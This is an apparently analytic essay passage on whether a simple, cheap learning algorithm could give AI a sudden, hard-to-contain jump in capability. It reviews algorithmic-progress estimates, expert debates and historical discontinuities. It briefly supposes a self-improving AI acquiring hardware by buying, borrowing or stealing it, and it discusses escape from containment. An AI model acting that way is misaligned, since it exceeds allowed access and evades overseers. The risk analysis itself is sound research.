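These models used at most $10^{19}$ FLOP, about one two-millionth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for a large model, which has room to store mediocre material too. They also think the factor of 3.7 undervalues work on algorithms, because many of the new techniques were valuable for making large training runs possible, by preventing the calculations from becoming unstable or the chips from running out of memory. So the experiment supports the case for data in small models but doesn't show how much data and algorithms each contributed to the largest ones.

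Byrnes and others who believe in an undiscovered core could accept all of this, since people still learn from far less data than these systems do. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research to follow. Even if he is right about where progress will come from, the next idea could still need a lot of code or computing power.

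### Karpathy's cognitive core

Karpathy has also suggested that most of a model's weights may be unnecessary for thinking. In 2025 he proposed a "cognitive core", a model with perhaps a billion parameters that would keep the ability to reason but give up most of its encyclopaedic knowledge and look up facts when needed. He thinks that current models are so large partly because they store a great deal of low-quality text from the internet, and that this memorised material may even hold them back.

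A billion parameters take up 2 GB at 16 bits each. This is a thousandth the size of the trillion-parameter model, less than three times the size of the human genome, and small enough for an ordinary laptop.

However, the cognitive core is the result of training, not the program that starts the training. Developers would probably use larger models to choose or write its training data, so the first one could be very expensive to make. After that, anyone with the file could copy it in minutes. A small core would therefore make a dangerous system harder to contain, but not necessarily easier for a lone programmer to invent.

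It is also unclear how much knowledge a model can lose and still reason well. Looking up a theorem is easy for someone who knows it exists, but a model with little knowledge of mathematics might fail to identify which theorem to look up.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

A core algorithm that needs a lot of computing power today could need much less if methods keep improving. Researchers call this reduction algorithmic progress, though their estimates usually include gains from better data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of the commonly cited rate of 3× a year, which covers 2012 to 2023. At that rate, developers can match the previous year's model with a third of the computing power.

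Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to extend such estimates to newer models. No single test is suitable for both old and new models, because the old ones get nearly everything wrong or the new ones get nearly everything right. The researchers therefore used overlapping results from 179 models and 38 tests to place all the models on one scale. They assumed that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training computation $F$ as follows:

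$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

Here $k$ measures how much extra computing helps, and $b$ measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. Ho and colleagues estimated $k$ from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average $k$ was 0.168 and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed fell by a factor of $e^{1.77}$, or about 6, each year.

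The answer depends heavily on $k$. The Llama 2 family alone gives about 4×, and Llama 3.1 gives about 20×. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1× (no progress) to 50×.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, made a much higher estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how quickly developers can match an ability that others have already reached. For each of several test scores, the researcher found the models that reached it with less training computation than any before them, and drew a line through them. The median rate was 16× a year, and a weighted average gave about 60×. Allowing for other evidence, the researcher expected about 20×, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2× and 200×.

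The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports rates from about 2× to 30,000× for individual scores. A commenter suspected that two unusually inefficient models had inflated the results. The researcher removed them and still got a median of 16×, though the weighted average fell to 44×. The commenter agreed that the two models weren't the main cause.

Catching up can take much less computation than getting there first, because developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's performance with 3% of the training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the earlier model, and the method wouldn't have worked without that model.

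Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead of comparing published models. They removed modern features from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it needed. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. At the smallest scale, all the improvements they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, together reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 7.9.

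The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a large run in 2023, the total gain since 2012 was 3,360×. The change from LSTMs to early transformers accounted for 352×, and a better balance between network size and the amount of data added 3.7×. Together they made up 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The 2024 study had attributed only about 20% of the gains to the transformer.

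This extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters. The older networks might also have done better if people had spent as many years tuning them. Epoch AI considers the evidence important but far from conclusive.

| Source | What it covers | Fall in computing needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Models from 2012 to 2023 | 3× |
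| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models, without distilled ones | 6× (range 1× to 50×) |
| MIRI | The cheapest models to reach a given score, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extended to large training runs | 2.1× |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6× |
| Epoch AI | The author's overall guess, including later stages of training | 10× (range 2× to 50×) |

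These rates don't all measure the same thing, so averaging them would be a mistake. Byrnes similarly argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that three well-known estimates of about 3× or 4× don't confirm one another, because two concern training and the third concerns the cost of running a finished model, which fell mostly because of distillation.

### What the rates imply for a cheap core

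Byrnes guessed that one gaming card might be enough to train a human-level AI. At full speed, an RTX 4090 performs about $2.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP in a year, so GPT-4's training would have taken it about 7,600 years. If algorithmic progress continued at a steady rate from 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4, one card could train an equally capable model in a year by the following dates:

| Rate per year | Years of progress needed | Date |
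|---|---|---|
| 3× | 8.1 | 2030 |
| 6× | 5.0 | 2027 |
| 20× | 3.0 | 2025 |
| 60× | 2.2 | 2024 |

The last two dates have passed, and no well-known model fits the description. That suggests the catch-up rates don't hold for such small training runs. Even the slower rates would let many people train models as good as the best earlier models in a decade or so. But matching GPT-4 falls far short of superintelligence, and the methods that need the least computing power might depend on the output of larger models.

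Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of only about 20× at $10^{16}$ FLOP, which an RTX 4090 can perform in two minutes. Someone who tested the transformer at that scale might have thought it a modest improvement. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a similar pattern from a review of past research, in which the largest advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. This makes step 3, finding the program, harder for someone with little equipment.

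On the other hand, if two changes account for most of a decade's progress, then a few ideas can matter a great deal. Neither study rules out a different algorithm that does well even at a small scale, because their evidence comes from methods people have already found. Byrnes expects the brain's method to be unlike these.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on intelligence and its environment

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who later devised the ARC puzzles, argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone would do little, just as speeding up a conveyor belt doesn't speed up the rest of a factory. He pointed out that children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world.

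Chollet also argued that no individual could build a human-level AI, because it would take civilisation's books, computers and the work of countless people. For the same reason, he thought, a slightly superhuman AI could not build its successor alone. He accepted that feedback loops are common, but argued that other parts of the system always become bottlenecks. For example, science improves its own tools, yet he judged its progress to be roughly linear.

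Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had used the no-free-lunch theorem to deny that general intelligence exists, and Yudkowsky answered with a simple rule for predicting a possibly biased coin. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

After four heads and no tails, this is 5/6. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, so it is more general than always giving heads a probability of 73%. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, the rule settles near 50% and does not pick up the pattern. A person does notice the pattern, and is more general still. One learner can therefore be more general than another without doing well in every imaginable world.

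He answered the argument from high-IQ people by saying that humans differ little from one another compared with the differences that are possible. Even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but we can't infer from that whether humans can. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no human games and surpassed the best Go players after three days of playing against itself. Since it had passed centuries of human knowledge of Go this way, he saw no strong reason why another program couldn't do the same for scientific reasoning.

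AlphaGo Zero is a good example of a fairly simple learner that improved very quickly. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could generate as much reliable practice as it needed by playing against itself. Nobody can find out whether a drug is safe that way. Yudkowsky accepted that any learner needs some experience, but replied that this doesn't prove it needs a lot. He is right, but how much it needs is still an open question.

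Both men's arguments look different now. In 2017 Chollet could argue that every existing AI was extremely specialised, which is no longer true. But language models became general by learning from a huge record of human culture, which fits his emphasis on culture. Depending on that record might not slow a new AI down much until it has to discover things nobody has written down.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially for long periods despite many bottlenecks. This refutes the claim that feedback never produces exponential growth, but it doesn't show that growth would be sudden, since the economy takes decades to double. He also guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, because experiments would still take time, though this would still fit half a century of research into one year.

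### The argument from computational complexity

Another objection is that intelligence gets harder to increase as it rises. The writer and technologist Ramez Naam imagined that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Suppose an AI is twice as intelligent as the team that built it, and can therefore solve a design problem twice as hard. Its successor would be $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. The next generation would be weaker again.

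Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could copy itself, producing a successor with 100% of its intelligence. He adds that Naam's model holds computing power fixed, whereas an AI can use more machines or take more time if each improvement is harder than the last. Growth also doesn't have to continue forever to be dangerous, because it might stop far above human ability.

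Branwen argues more broadly that complexity theory usually describes how hard it is to solve the hardest cases exactly. Finding the shortest route through many cities is extremely difficult in general, but people have found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible, which is close enough for most purposes.

Small advantages can also add up. Branwen calculates from chess ratings that the best program of 2016 would be expected to win about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would have about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. So even if extra computing power produces smaller and smaller gains in skill, those gains could still decide who wins.

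This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks complexity theory makes powerful AI impossible, and Branwen concludes only that the theory is weak evidence either way. But his suggestion that an AI could use more machines weakens the most frightening version of the core-algorithm claim. If the program needs a thousand times more hardware for its next improvement, it has to buy, borrow or steal that hardware, which takes time and gives people a chance to notice.

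### Feedback in AI research

AI companies now use their models to help develop new ones, so researchers can start to look for feedback in practice. Epoch AI describes a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI software, and the better software provides more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Whether this accelerates depends on the returns to research. The returns are 1 if doubling the total research effort to date doubles the software's efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples the efficiency. When returns are above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, and when they are below 1, the process slows down.

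Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's article says they are too low in one respect, because they assume software improves 3× a year when the true rate may be nearer 10×. But they may also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which would make them too high. The article leans against an explosion but gives about a 15% chance that software efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in a year once AI does the research.

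A shortage of data could also slow the loop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating. Patel and Han report a related suggestion from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could test many improvements in data simply by training models on different versions of the data.

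Ho and colleagues tested whether AI progress had already accelerated. Their measure of the most capable models' abilities rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, nearly twice as fast. That alone is weak evidence of feedback from self-improvement. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. They linked much of the progress after September 2024 to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress without any self-improvement.

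Even if AI systems take over a large share of the research, they may speed it up only modestly, because people still have to do the rest. Suppose AI did a quarter of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the other three-quarters at the same speed as before. Research would then go only $1/0.75$, or 1.33, times as fast. It would go twice as fast if AI did half the work instantly, and ten times as fast if AI did 90%. This is a rough guide, because AI might also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

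## How often one invention produces a sudden jump

Even if a compact core algorithm exists, researchers could reach it gradually, through many small improvements that the whole field can follow. For a catastrophe to happen, someone has to find the program (step 3), and its abilities have to rise too fast or too unexpectedly for people to contain it (step 5). The history of technology gives a rough idea of how often a single advance has far exceeded the earlier trend.

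### Measuring a jump in years

The main evidence comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), a historical survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. For each technology, the researchers chose a measure of progress, such as the longest bridge span, and worked out how fast the record had been rising. They then calculated how many years ahead of that trend each new record came.

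In their example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new development reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. Only five have passed, so the new record is 95 years ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly falls outside it. Whether a jump is robust is a matter of judgement. Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 20 had a jump of at least ten years, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of them.

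| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
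| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of an explosive for its weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

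A big number in the last column doesn't always mean a big change in the world. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A ship would have been faster for any message longer than 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years. Its lead also shrinks from 400 years to 11 or 13 if the curve used to extend the trend reflects the fact that warships had been growing at an accelerating rate.

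The researchers found no ten-year jump in deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, and no robust one from the printing press or Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They also looked at two trends in AI. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by ten years between 1984 and 2018, and accuracy at recognising images did not in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the main contest and led much of the field to switch to neural networks.

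### What the survey implies for AI

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained jumps. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain them, so they treat the figure as a loose upper bound, and it isn't an estimate of the chance that AI will jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. If only a third of those would qualify as large and robust, as its author supposes at one point, the figure falls to 8%.

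These percentages also cover long stretches of history, so a trend might have had its one jump in 1858 and grown smoothly since. In an average year, the chance of a large, robust jump in a given trend was about 0.1%.

A better number for this question is the share of all progress in the trends that came from large, robust jumps, which was about 14%. If human-level ability is just another point on a trend, 14% is a rough estimate of the chance that AI reaches it in such a jump. The estimate is probably too high because of how the researchers chose the trends.

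Large jumps were also more common in some kinds of measure than in others. Sixteen of the trends tracked a desirable feature of a product other than its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These trends had 32 of the 39 large jumps, counting jumps that weren't robust. Six trends tracked something closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and had no large jumps. General problem-solving ability is more like the second group, although six trends are too few to show much.

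Several of the jumps happened because steady progress crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as an ocean liner, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but the speed record for crossing the Atlantic didn't change as a result until 1919, when one had enough range to make the trip and the record jumped to reflect sixteen years of improvement at once. Grace points out that someone who tracked the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump from the first intercontinental missile, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to get that far.

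Progress often speeds up after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. So even if the first jump in AI were harmless, the next advance might come sooner than people expected.

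### The "one algorithm" argument

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* collects reasons to think AI will be an exception. AGI is artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI. One of the reasons, called "one algorithm", is close to the core-algorithm claim. People may discover a simple technology in very few steps, perhaps one, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring an enormous gain. Intelligence might be such a technology, either because evolution's fairly quick production of it suggests that it is simple, or because the kind of thinking that Go requires might be nearly enough for a wide range of intellectual work.

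Finding a compact core algorithm could cause a sudden jump if people don't already have it. But if current neural networks are already that algorithm, most of the remaining work is to run them on more hardware, which usually brings gradual progress.

AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are still rare. Even if simple inventions cause more than their share of jumps, the chance that any particular one does so is low. The group would find the argument compelling if it learned that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps, a pattern earlier research had missed.

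Karpathy's 200-line training program gives some support to the first condition, at least for a learner with plenty of data and computing power. The second condition remains open. The group called large jumps extremely rare when it had verified only about five examples, but Grace wrote after the full survey that they were more common than she had thought. Earlier, in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), she had found none of the arguments for a jump especially compelling, but suspected she was missing something because many thoughtful people disagreed.

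### Hanson and Yudkowsky on architecture and content

Whether one discovery could produce a jump depends on where ability comes from. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Hanson thought that most of a mind's ability comes from content, a vast number of facts, skills and methods that are each useful in a few situations. He thought a better architecture (the overall design that learns and uses the content) would help, but that no single project could quickly build up the content it would also need. He expected AI developers to trade content with one another, as companies trade parts, and so to improve together. He admired Cyc, Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

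Yudkowsky thought a few insights about architecture could matter more than all that content, because a good enough architecture would acquire the content itself. He pointed out, as Byrnes later did, that evolution had to change little after humans split from chimpanzees to produce a single brain that could learn both chemistry and rocketry.

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2017, after AlphaGo Zero's success at Go, which Yudkowsky counted as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He wanted to know how many such tools a general mind would need, which he couldn't learn from one more success at a narrow task.

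Large language models support Yudkowsky in that one architecture learns many subjects without anything like Cyc's staff, but they also support Hanson in that it needs a vast amount of existing text to do so. Whether a new learner would produce a sudden jump depends mainly on how long it would take to learn what it needs. Much of the content is now online, so a better architecture could learn it in one training run. Hanson's argument applies more strongly to skills that people haven't written down, which a new system would have to learn by practice.

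### Christiano and Yudkowsky on secrets in a crowded field

Hanson's argument concerns what happens after a discovery. In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, debated whether an extremely valuable idea could remain undiscovered in a field full of people looking for it.

Christiano thought one invention was unlikely to produce a sudden jump, because valuable technology generally takes a lot of work and bigger rewards generally attract more people to do it. He argued that the more people have searched an area, the more confident we can be that doing much better will take many further pieces of work rather than one small idea. The Wright brothers could get ahead because few people were trying to build aeroplanes, since an aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered.

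Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but thought that Christiano's conclusion needed stronger assumptions. The work might need 20 or 200 people instead of billions of dollars, and early versions might not earn anything. He also thought core research teams often gain little from growing past about 50 people. He compared AI to the first nuclear reactor, which was close to critical an hour before it reached that point but was not close to being as useful. Similarly, he said, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not just fly 80% slower than the plane that succeeded.

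Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one prediction they disagreed about. The transformer had greatly reduced the computing needed for translation, and Christiano read the original results as a saving of roughly 100× for English to German and 10× for English to French. He didn't expect more gains that large, and said that in a few years even a 4× gain from one clever idea would surprise him. Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the transformer's.

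Christiano has the better record so far, though the evidence is limited. In the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, the largest gain after the transformer was only 3.7×. But their estimates stop in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Those models are hard to compare because they also use extra computing each time they answer.

Others in the exchange disagreed about whether past inventions were relevant. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, would start from a base rate of around 5% and depart from it only for a specific reason. Someone in 1800 who heard that a future bomb would use new physics would have such a reason, but Shah saw nothing comparable in AI. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought the base rate for all technologies hardly mattered, and compared relying on it to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. His reason was that humans had already shown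 what general intelligence can do.

Bensinger's argument is good evidence that human-level AI would eventually be powerful, but weaker evidence that the power would arrive suddenly, because an important technology can still improve in small steps. Carl Shulman also objected that finding a secret algorithm just as AI starts to speed up AI research would require a rare event at a particular time, and that the acceleration could happen without that discovery.

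A later commenter pointed out that Christiano's argument can be defended after any surprise by saying that the problem wasn't really crowded. Few people were building aeroplanes in 1903, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. AI research is extremely crowded today, but far fewer people are searching for the learning algorithm of the human cortex. Byrnes expects the discovery to come from this smaller field, where Christiano's argument is weaker.

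### Bitcoin, wheeled suitcases and nuclear chain reactions

Byrnes considered the objection that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it already. He conceded that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he listed a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture with a million-dollar prize for a proof. Mathematicians' long failure to prove it doesn't show that a proof would be complicated, since many proofs look simple once someone has found them.

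The wheeled suitcase is the clearest example of an invention that came late. Bernard Sadow, who worked for an American luggage company, applied for a patent on one in 1970, thousands of years after the invention of the wheel. Robert Plath, an airline pilot, invented the version with a long handle in 1987. This shows that a large industry can overlook a simple and profitable idea. The wheeled suitcase wasn't a leap in capability, though, because porters and luggage trolleys could already move heavy bags, and nobody gained power over anyone else by having one first.

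Bitcoin is a better example. Its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, described it in 2008, and the design relied mostly on older techniques. Adam Back had published one of the main ones in 1997, a way for a computer to prove that it has done a large amount of calculation. Bitcoin could have arrived several years earlier. It was a leap in one respect, since it let strangers exchange digital money without trusting a bank or company to keep the accounts. Yudkowsky asked which earlier currency had all but one of Nakamoto's ideas and a tenth as many transactions. But Bitcoin itself was the crude early version. In 2010 a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas, and governments had years to respond before the currency became important.

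Nuclear chain reactions did lead to an enormous leap. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. But the idea behind them was new, not an old one that everyone had overlooked. Physicists discovered the neutron in 1932 and nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Byrnes accepts that the physics had to come first, and asks whether some missing piece of understanding could be delaying AI in the same way. That is possible, but the bomb then needed a government project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, far beyond the resources of one person with a laptop.

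The superconductor from Grace's list may support Byrnes's argument better than any of his own examples. Physicists had studied superconductivity since 1911, and many thought theory ruled it out above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero). In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts above 90 kelvin. Students can make it in a school laboratory by mixing and baking powders. So a short recipe went undiscovered for decades in an established field, partly because experts thought the search was hopeless, and finding it produced a large jump in the temperature at which materials were known to superconduct. The practical effects came much more slowly, because the ceramic is brittle and hard to make into wire.

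These cases show that a valuable simple idea can go unnoticed, which refutes the strong form of the objection. But none of them combines a simple idea, a cheap first version and an immediate change in who holds power.

These examples also suggest when people would get a warning. The superconductor's discoverers were following up a related material from the year before, which superconducted at around 30 degrees above absolute zero. At the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team measured the neutrons after adding each layer and could predict when the reaction would sustain itself. An observer would have learned very little from the reactor's power, which was initially only about half a watt. The public got no warning because the project was secret.

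For a new learning algorithm, the equivalent of Fermi's measurement might be how quickly its results improve with more data and computing power. The transformer's advantage was modest in small tests and grew with scale, so comparing rates of improvement would have revealed more than comparing scores. But Byrnes expects few people to make this comparison for a new kind of AI, which would look unimpressive next to language models until it could do something they couldn't. He thinks superintelligence could follow anywhere from immediately to two years after that point.

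One reply, suggested by Christiano's view, is that impressive systems should appear before the algorithm is very good, because developers can make up for a clumsy algorithm with more hardware, more copies and longer running times. Byrnes answers that progress will be gradual only if some problem is slow to fix, and he can't think what that problem would be here. Past inventions suggest some candidates, such as the aeroplane's limited range or the ceramic's brittleness. Inventors often discover which problem will be slow to fix only after they have a working version.

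### Updating on decades of failed search

People have looked for general learning algorithms for about 70 years. How much should their failure lower someone's estimate that a hidden simple algorithm exists? Suppose it means a short program, unlike current methods, that would learn as well as a person on affordable hardware. Let $p$ be the estimate before considering the search, and let $q$ be the chance that the search would have found the algorithm if it existed. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

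$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

The value of $q$ depends on two things. One is the share $s$ of plausible designs that researchers have tried, with the more promising designs counting for more. The other is the share $h$ of those trials that had enough computing power for the right design to show what it could do. If every adequate trial would have succeeded, and somebody would have noticed, then $q = sh$. With an invented starting estimate of 30%, the results are as follows:

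| Designs tried ($s$) | Trials with enough hardware ($h$) | Chance of having found it ($q$) | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 90% | 18% | 26% |
| 80% | 25% | 20% | 26% |
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 11% |

Failing to find something is strong evidence against it only if the search was broad and well equipped. For example, researchers were already training neural networks by gradient descent in the 1980s, but many people later lost interest, and a survey in 2000 might have listed the method as a failed idea. The same basic method won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest once researchers had fast graphics cards and enough labelled pictures.

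The price of computing gives a rough value for $h$. One reader of Byrnes's essay put the computation in a human lifetime at about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and estimated that it cost about 200,000 dollars in 2025 and would cost about 30,000 in 2030. If prices had always fallen at that rate, the same computation would have cost about 9 million dollars in 2015 and 400 million in 2005. Hardly anyone could have afforded to try many designs, so for an algorithm that needs this much computing, $h$ is small and the failed search is only weak evidence that no such algorithm exists.

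The smallest training figure that follows from Byrnes's own estimates is $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, which is 500 times less. By the same calculation, that much training would have cost about 800,000 dollars in 2005 and 18,000 in 2015, so well-funded laboratories could have tried such an algorithm for about two decades and ordinary university groups for about one. This makes $h$ much higher. The failed search therefore counts most against the most frightening version of the claim, in which anyone could train the program on a gaming card.

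A believer can still argue that $q$ is low because researchers have tried only a tiny share of the plausible designs. But if 70 years of work had only a 5% chance of success, another decade at the same pace would probably fail too, which makes step 3 less likely in the near future. The pace may increase, however, because far more people now work on AI and AI systems have begun to do some of the research.

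## Asteroid impacts and grey goo as comparison cases

Nobody can count undiscovered learning algorithms, so any starting estimate of the chance that one exists is partly a guess. There is better evidence about some other unlikely catastrophes. Astronomers have measured how often asteroids hit the Earth. In the hypothetical grey goo scenario, machines destroy the biosphere by using its material to copy themselves, but physics limits how fast they could spread.

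### Impact rates

Craters provide the long-term record of impacts. Geologists have confirmed only about 200 on Earth, because erosion and moving crust destroy craters and the sea hides them. The Moon preserves craters for billions of years, so researchers count those above a certain size on a lunar plain and work out the plain's age from rocks that astronauts brought back. Dividing the count by the age and the area gives a rate, which they adjust for Earth's larger size and stronger gravity. A crater is very roughly 10 to 20 times as wide as the object that made it, so its width indicates the object's size.

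Telescope surveys miss some of the asteroids that exist today, but astronomers can estimate how many. If a new survey finds 100 near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km wide, and 95 of them are already in the catalogues, then the catalogues probably contain about 95% of all such asteroids.

NASA's rounded figures for the average time between impacts are as follows:

| Width of object | Average time between impacts | Likely effect |
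|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1 year | A bright fireball |
| 25 m | 100 years | An explosion in the air that damages buildings |
| 140 m | 20,000 years | Destruction across a region |
| 1 km | 700,000 years | Worldwide damage to climate and harvests |
| 10 km | 100 to 200 million years | Mass extinction |

There are about 900 near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km wide. If one of them hits the Earth every 700,000 years on average, the average asteroid in the group has about a 1 in 630 million chance of hitting in any given year.

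For someone who knew only the rate, the chance of at least one such impact in the next century would be

$$1 - e^{-100/700{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{7{,}000}.$$

But astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids, and none of those will hit the Earth in the next century. If the undiscovered 5% are as likely to hit as the average, the chance of an impact in that time falls to about 1 in 140,000. An older estimate of one impact every 500,000 years gives a chance of 1 in 5,000 before the search and 1 in 100,000 after it.

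This twentyfold reduction came entirely from new information, not from deflecting any asteroids. But the undiscovered asteroids may have been missed because their orbits make them hard to see, in which case they may not be typical. The calculation also excludes comets from the outer solar system, which arrive with much less notice.

Searching for a core algorithm can't reduce the risk the way searching for asteroids does. Astronomers know roughly how many large asteroids there are and can project each one's orbit a century ahead. AI researchers have no similar estimate of how many dangerous programs there are, and finding that one program is safe gives them little evidence about the next.

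### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The estimated chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth can change quickly as new data come in. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and soon found that it might hit on 22 December 2032. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) reports that the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning two days later, on 29 January.

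The probability then rose to 2.3%. SciTechDaily's *NASA Just Doubled the Odds of an Asteroid Impact* gives the asteroid's two hazard ratings at that point. The asteroid scored 3 out of 10 on the Torino scale, which is meant for the public, because it could cause local damage but not a global disaster. It scored −0.32 on the Palermo scale, which astronomers use to compare an object with the background risk from others of similar size. The Palermo scale is logarithmic, and $10^{-0.32}$ is about 0.48, so 2024 YR4 was roughly half as likely to hit the Earth as all the other objects of its size combined over the same years.

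The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth peaked at 3.1%, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*. By the end of February 2025, astronomers had ruled out an impact.

The impact probability rose and then collapsed for the same reason. Astronomers could say only that the asteroid would pass somewhere along a certain stretch of space in 2032, and each observation shortened that stretch. In a simple model, the Earth is a target 13,000 km wide, and the asteroid is equally likely to pass through any part of the stretch. The Earth covers 1% of a stretch 1.3 million km long and 3.1% of one 420,000 km long. Better measurements therefore raise the probability while the Earth stays inside the stretch, but it drops to almost zero once the Earth falls outside.

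The all-clear is consistent with the 3.1% estimate, because 31 out of 32 warnings at that level should end this way. Accuracy also limits how often estimates should rise. If 1% of the objects that reach a 1% estimate go on to hit the Earth, no more than about a third of those objects should ever reach 3.1%. If more did, and the 3.1% estimates were also accurate, more than 1% of the original objects would hit.

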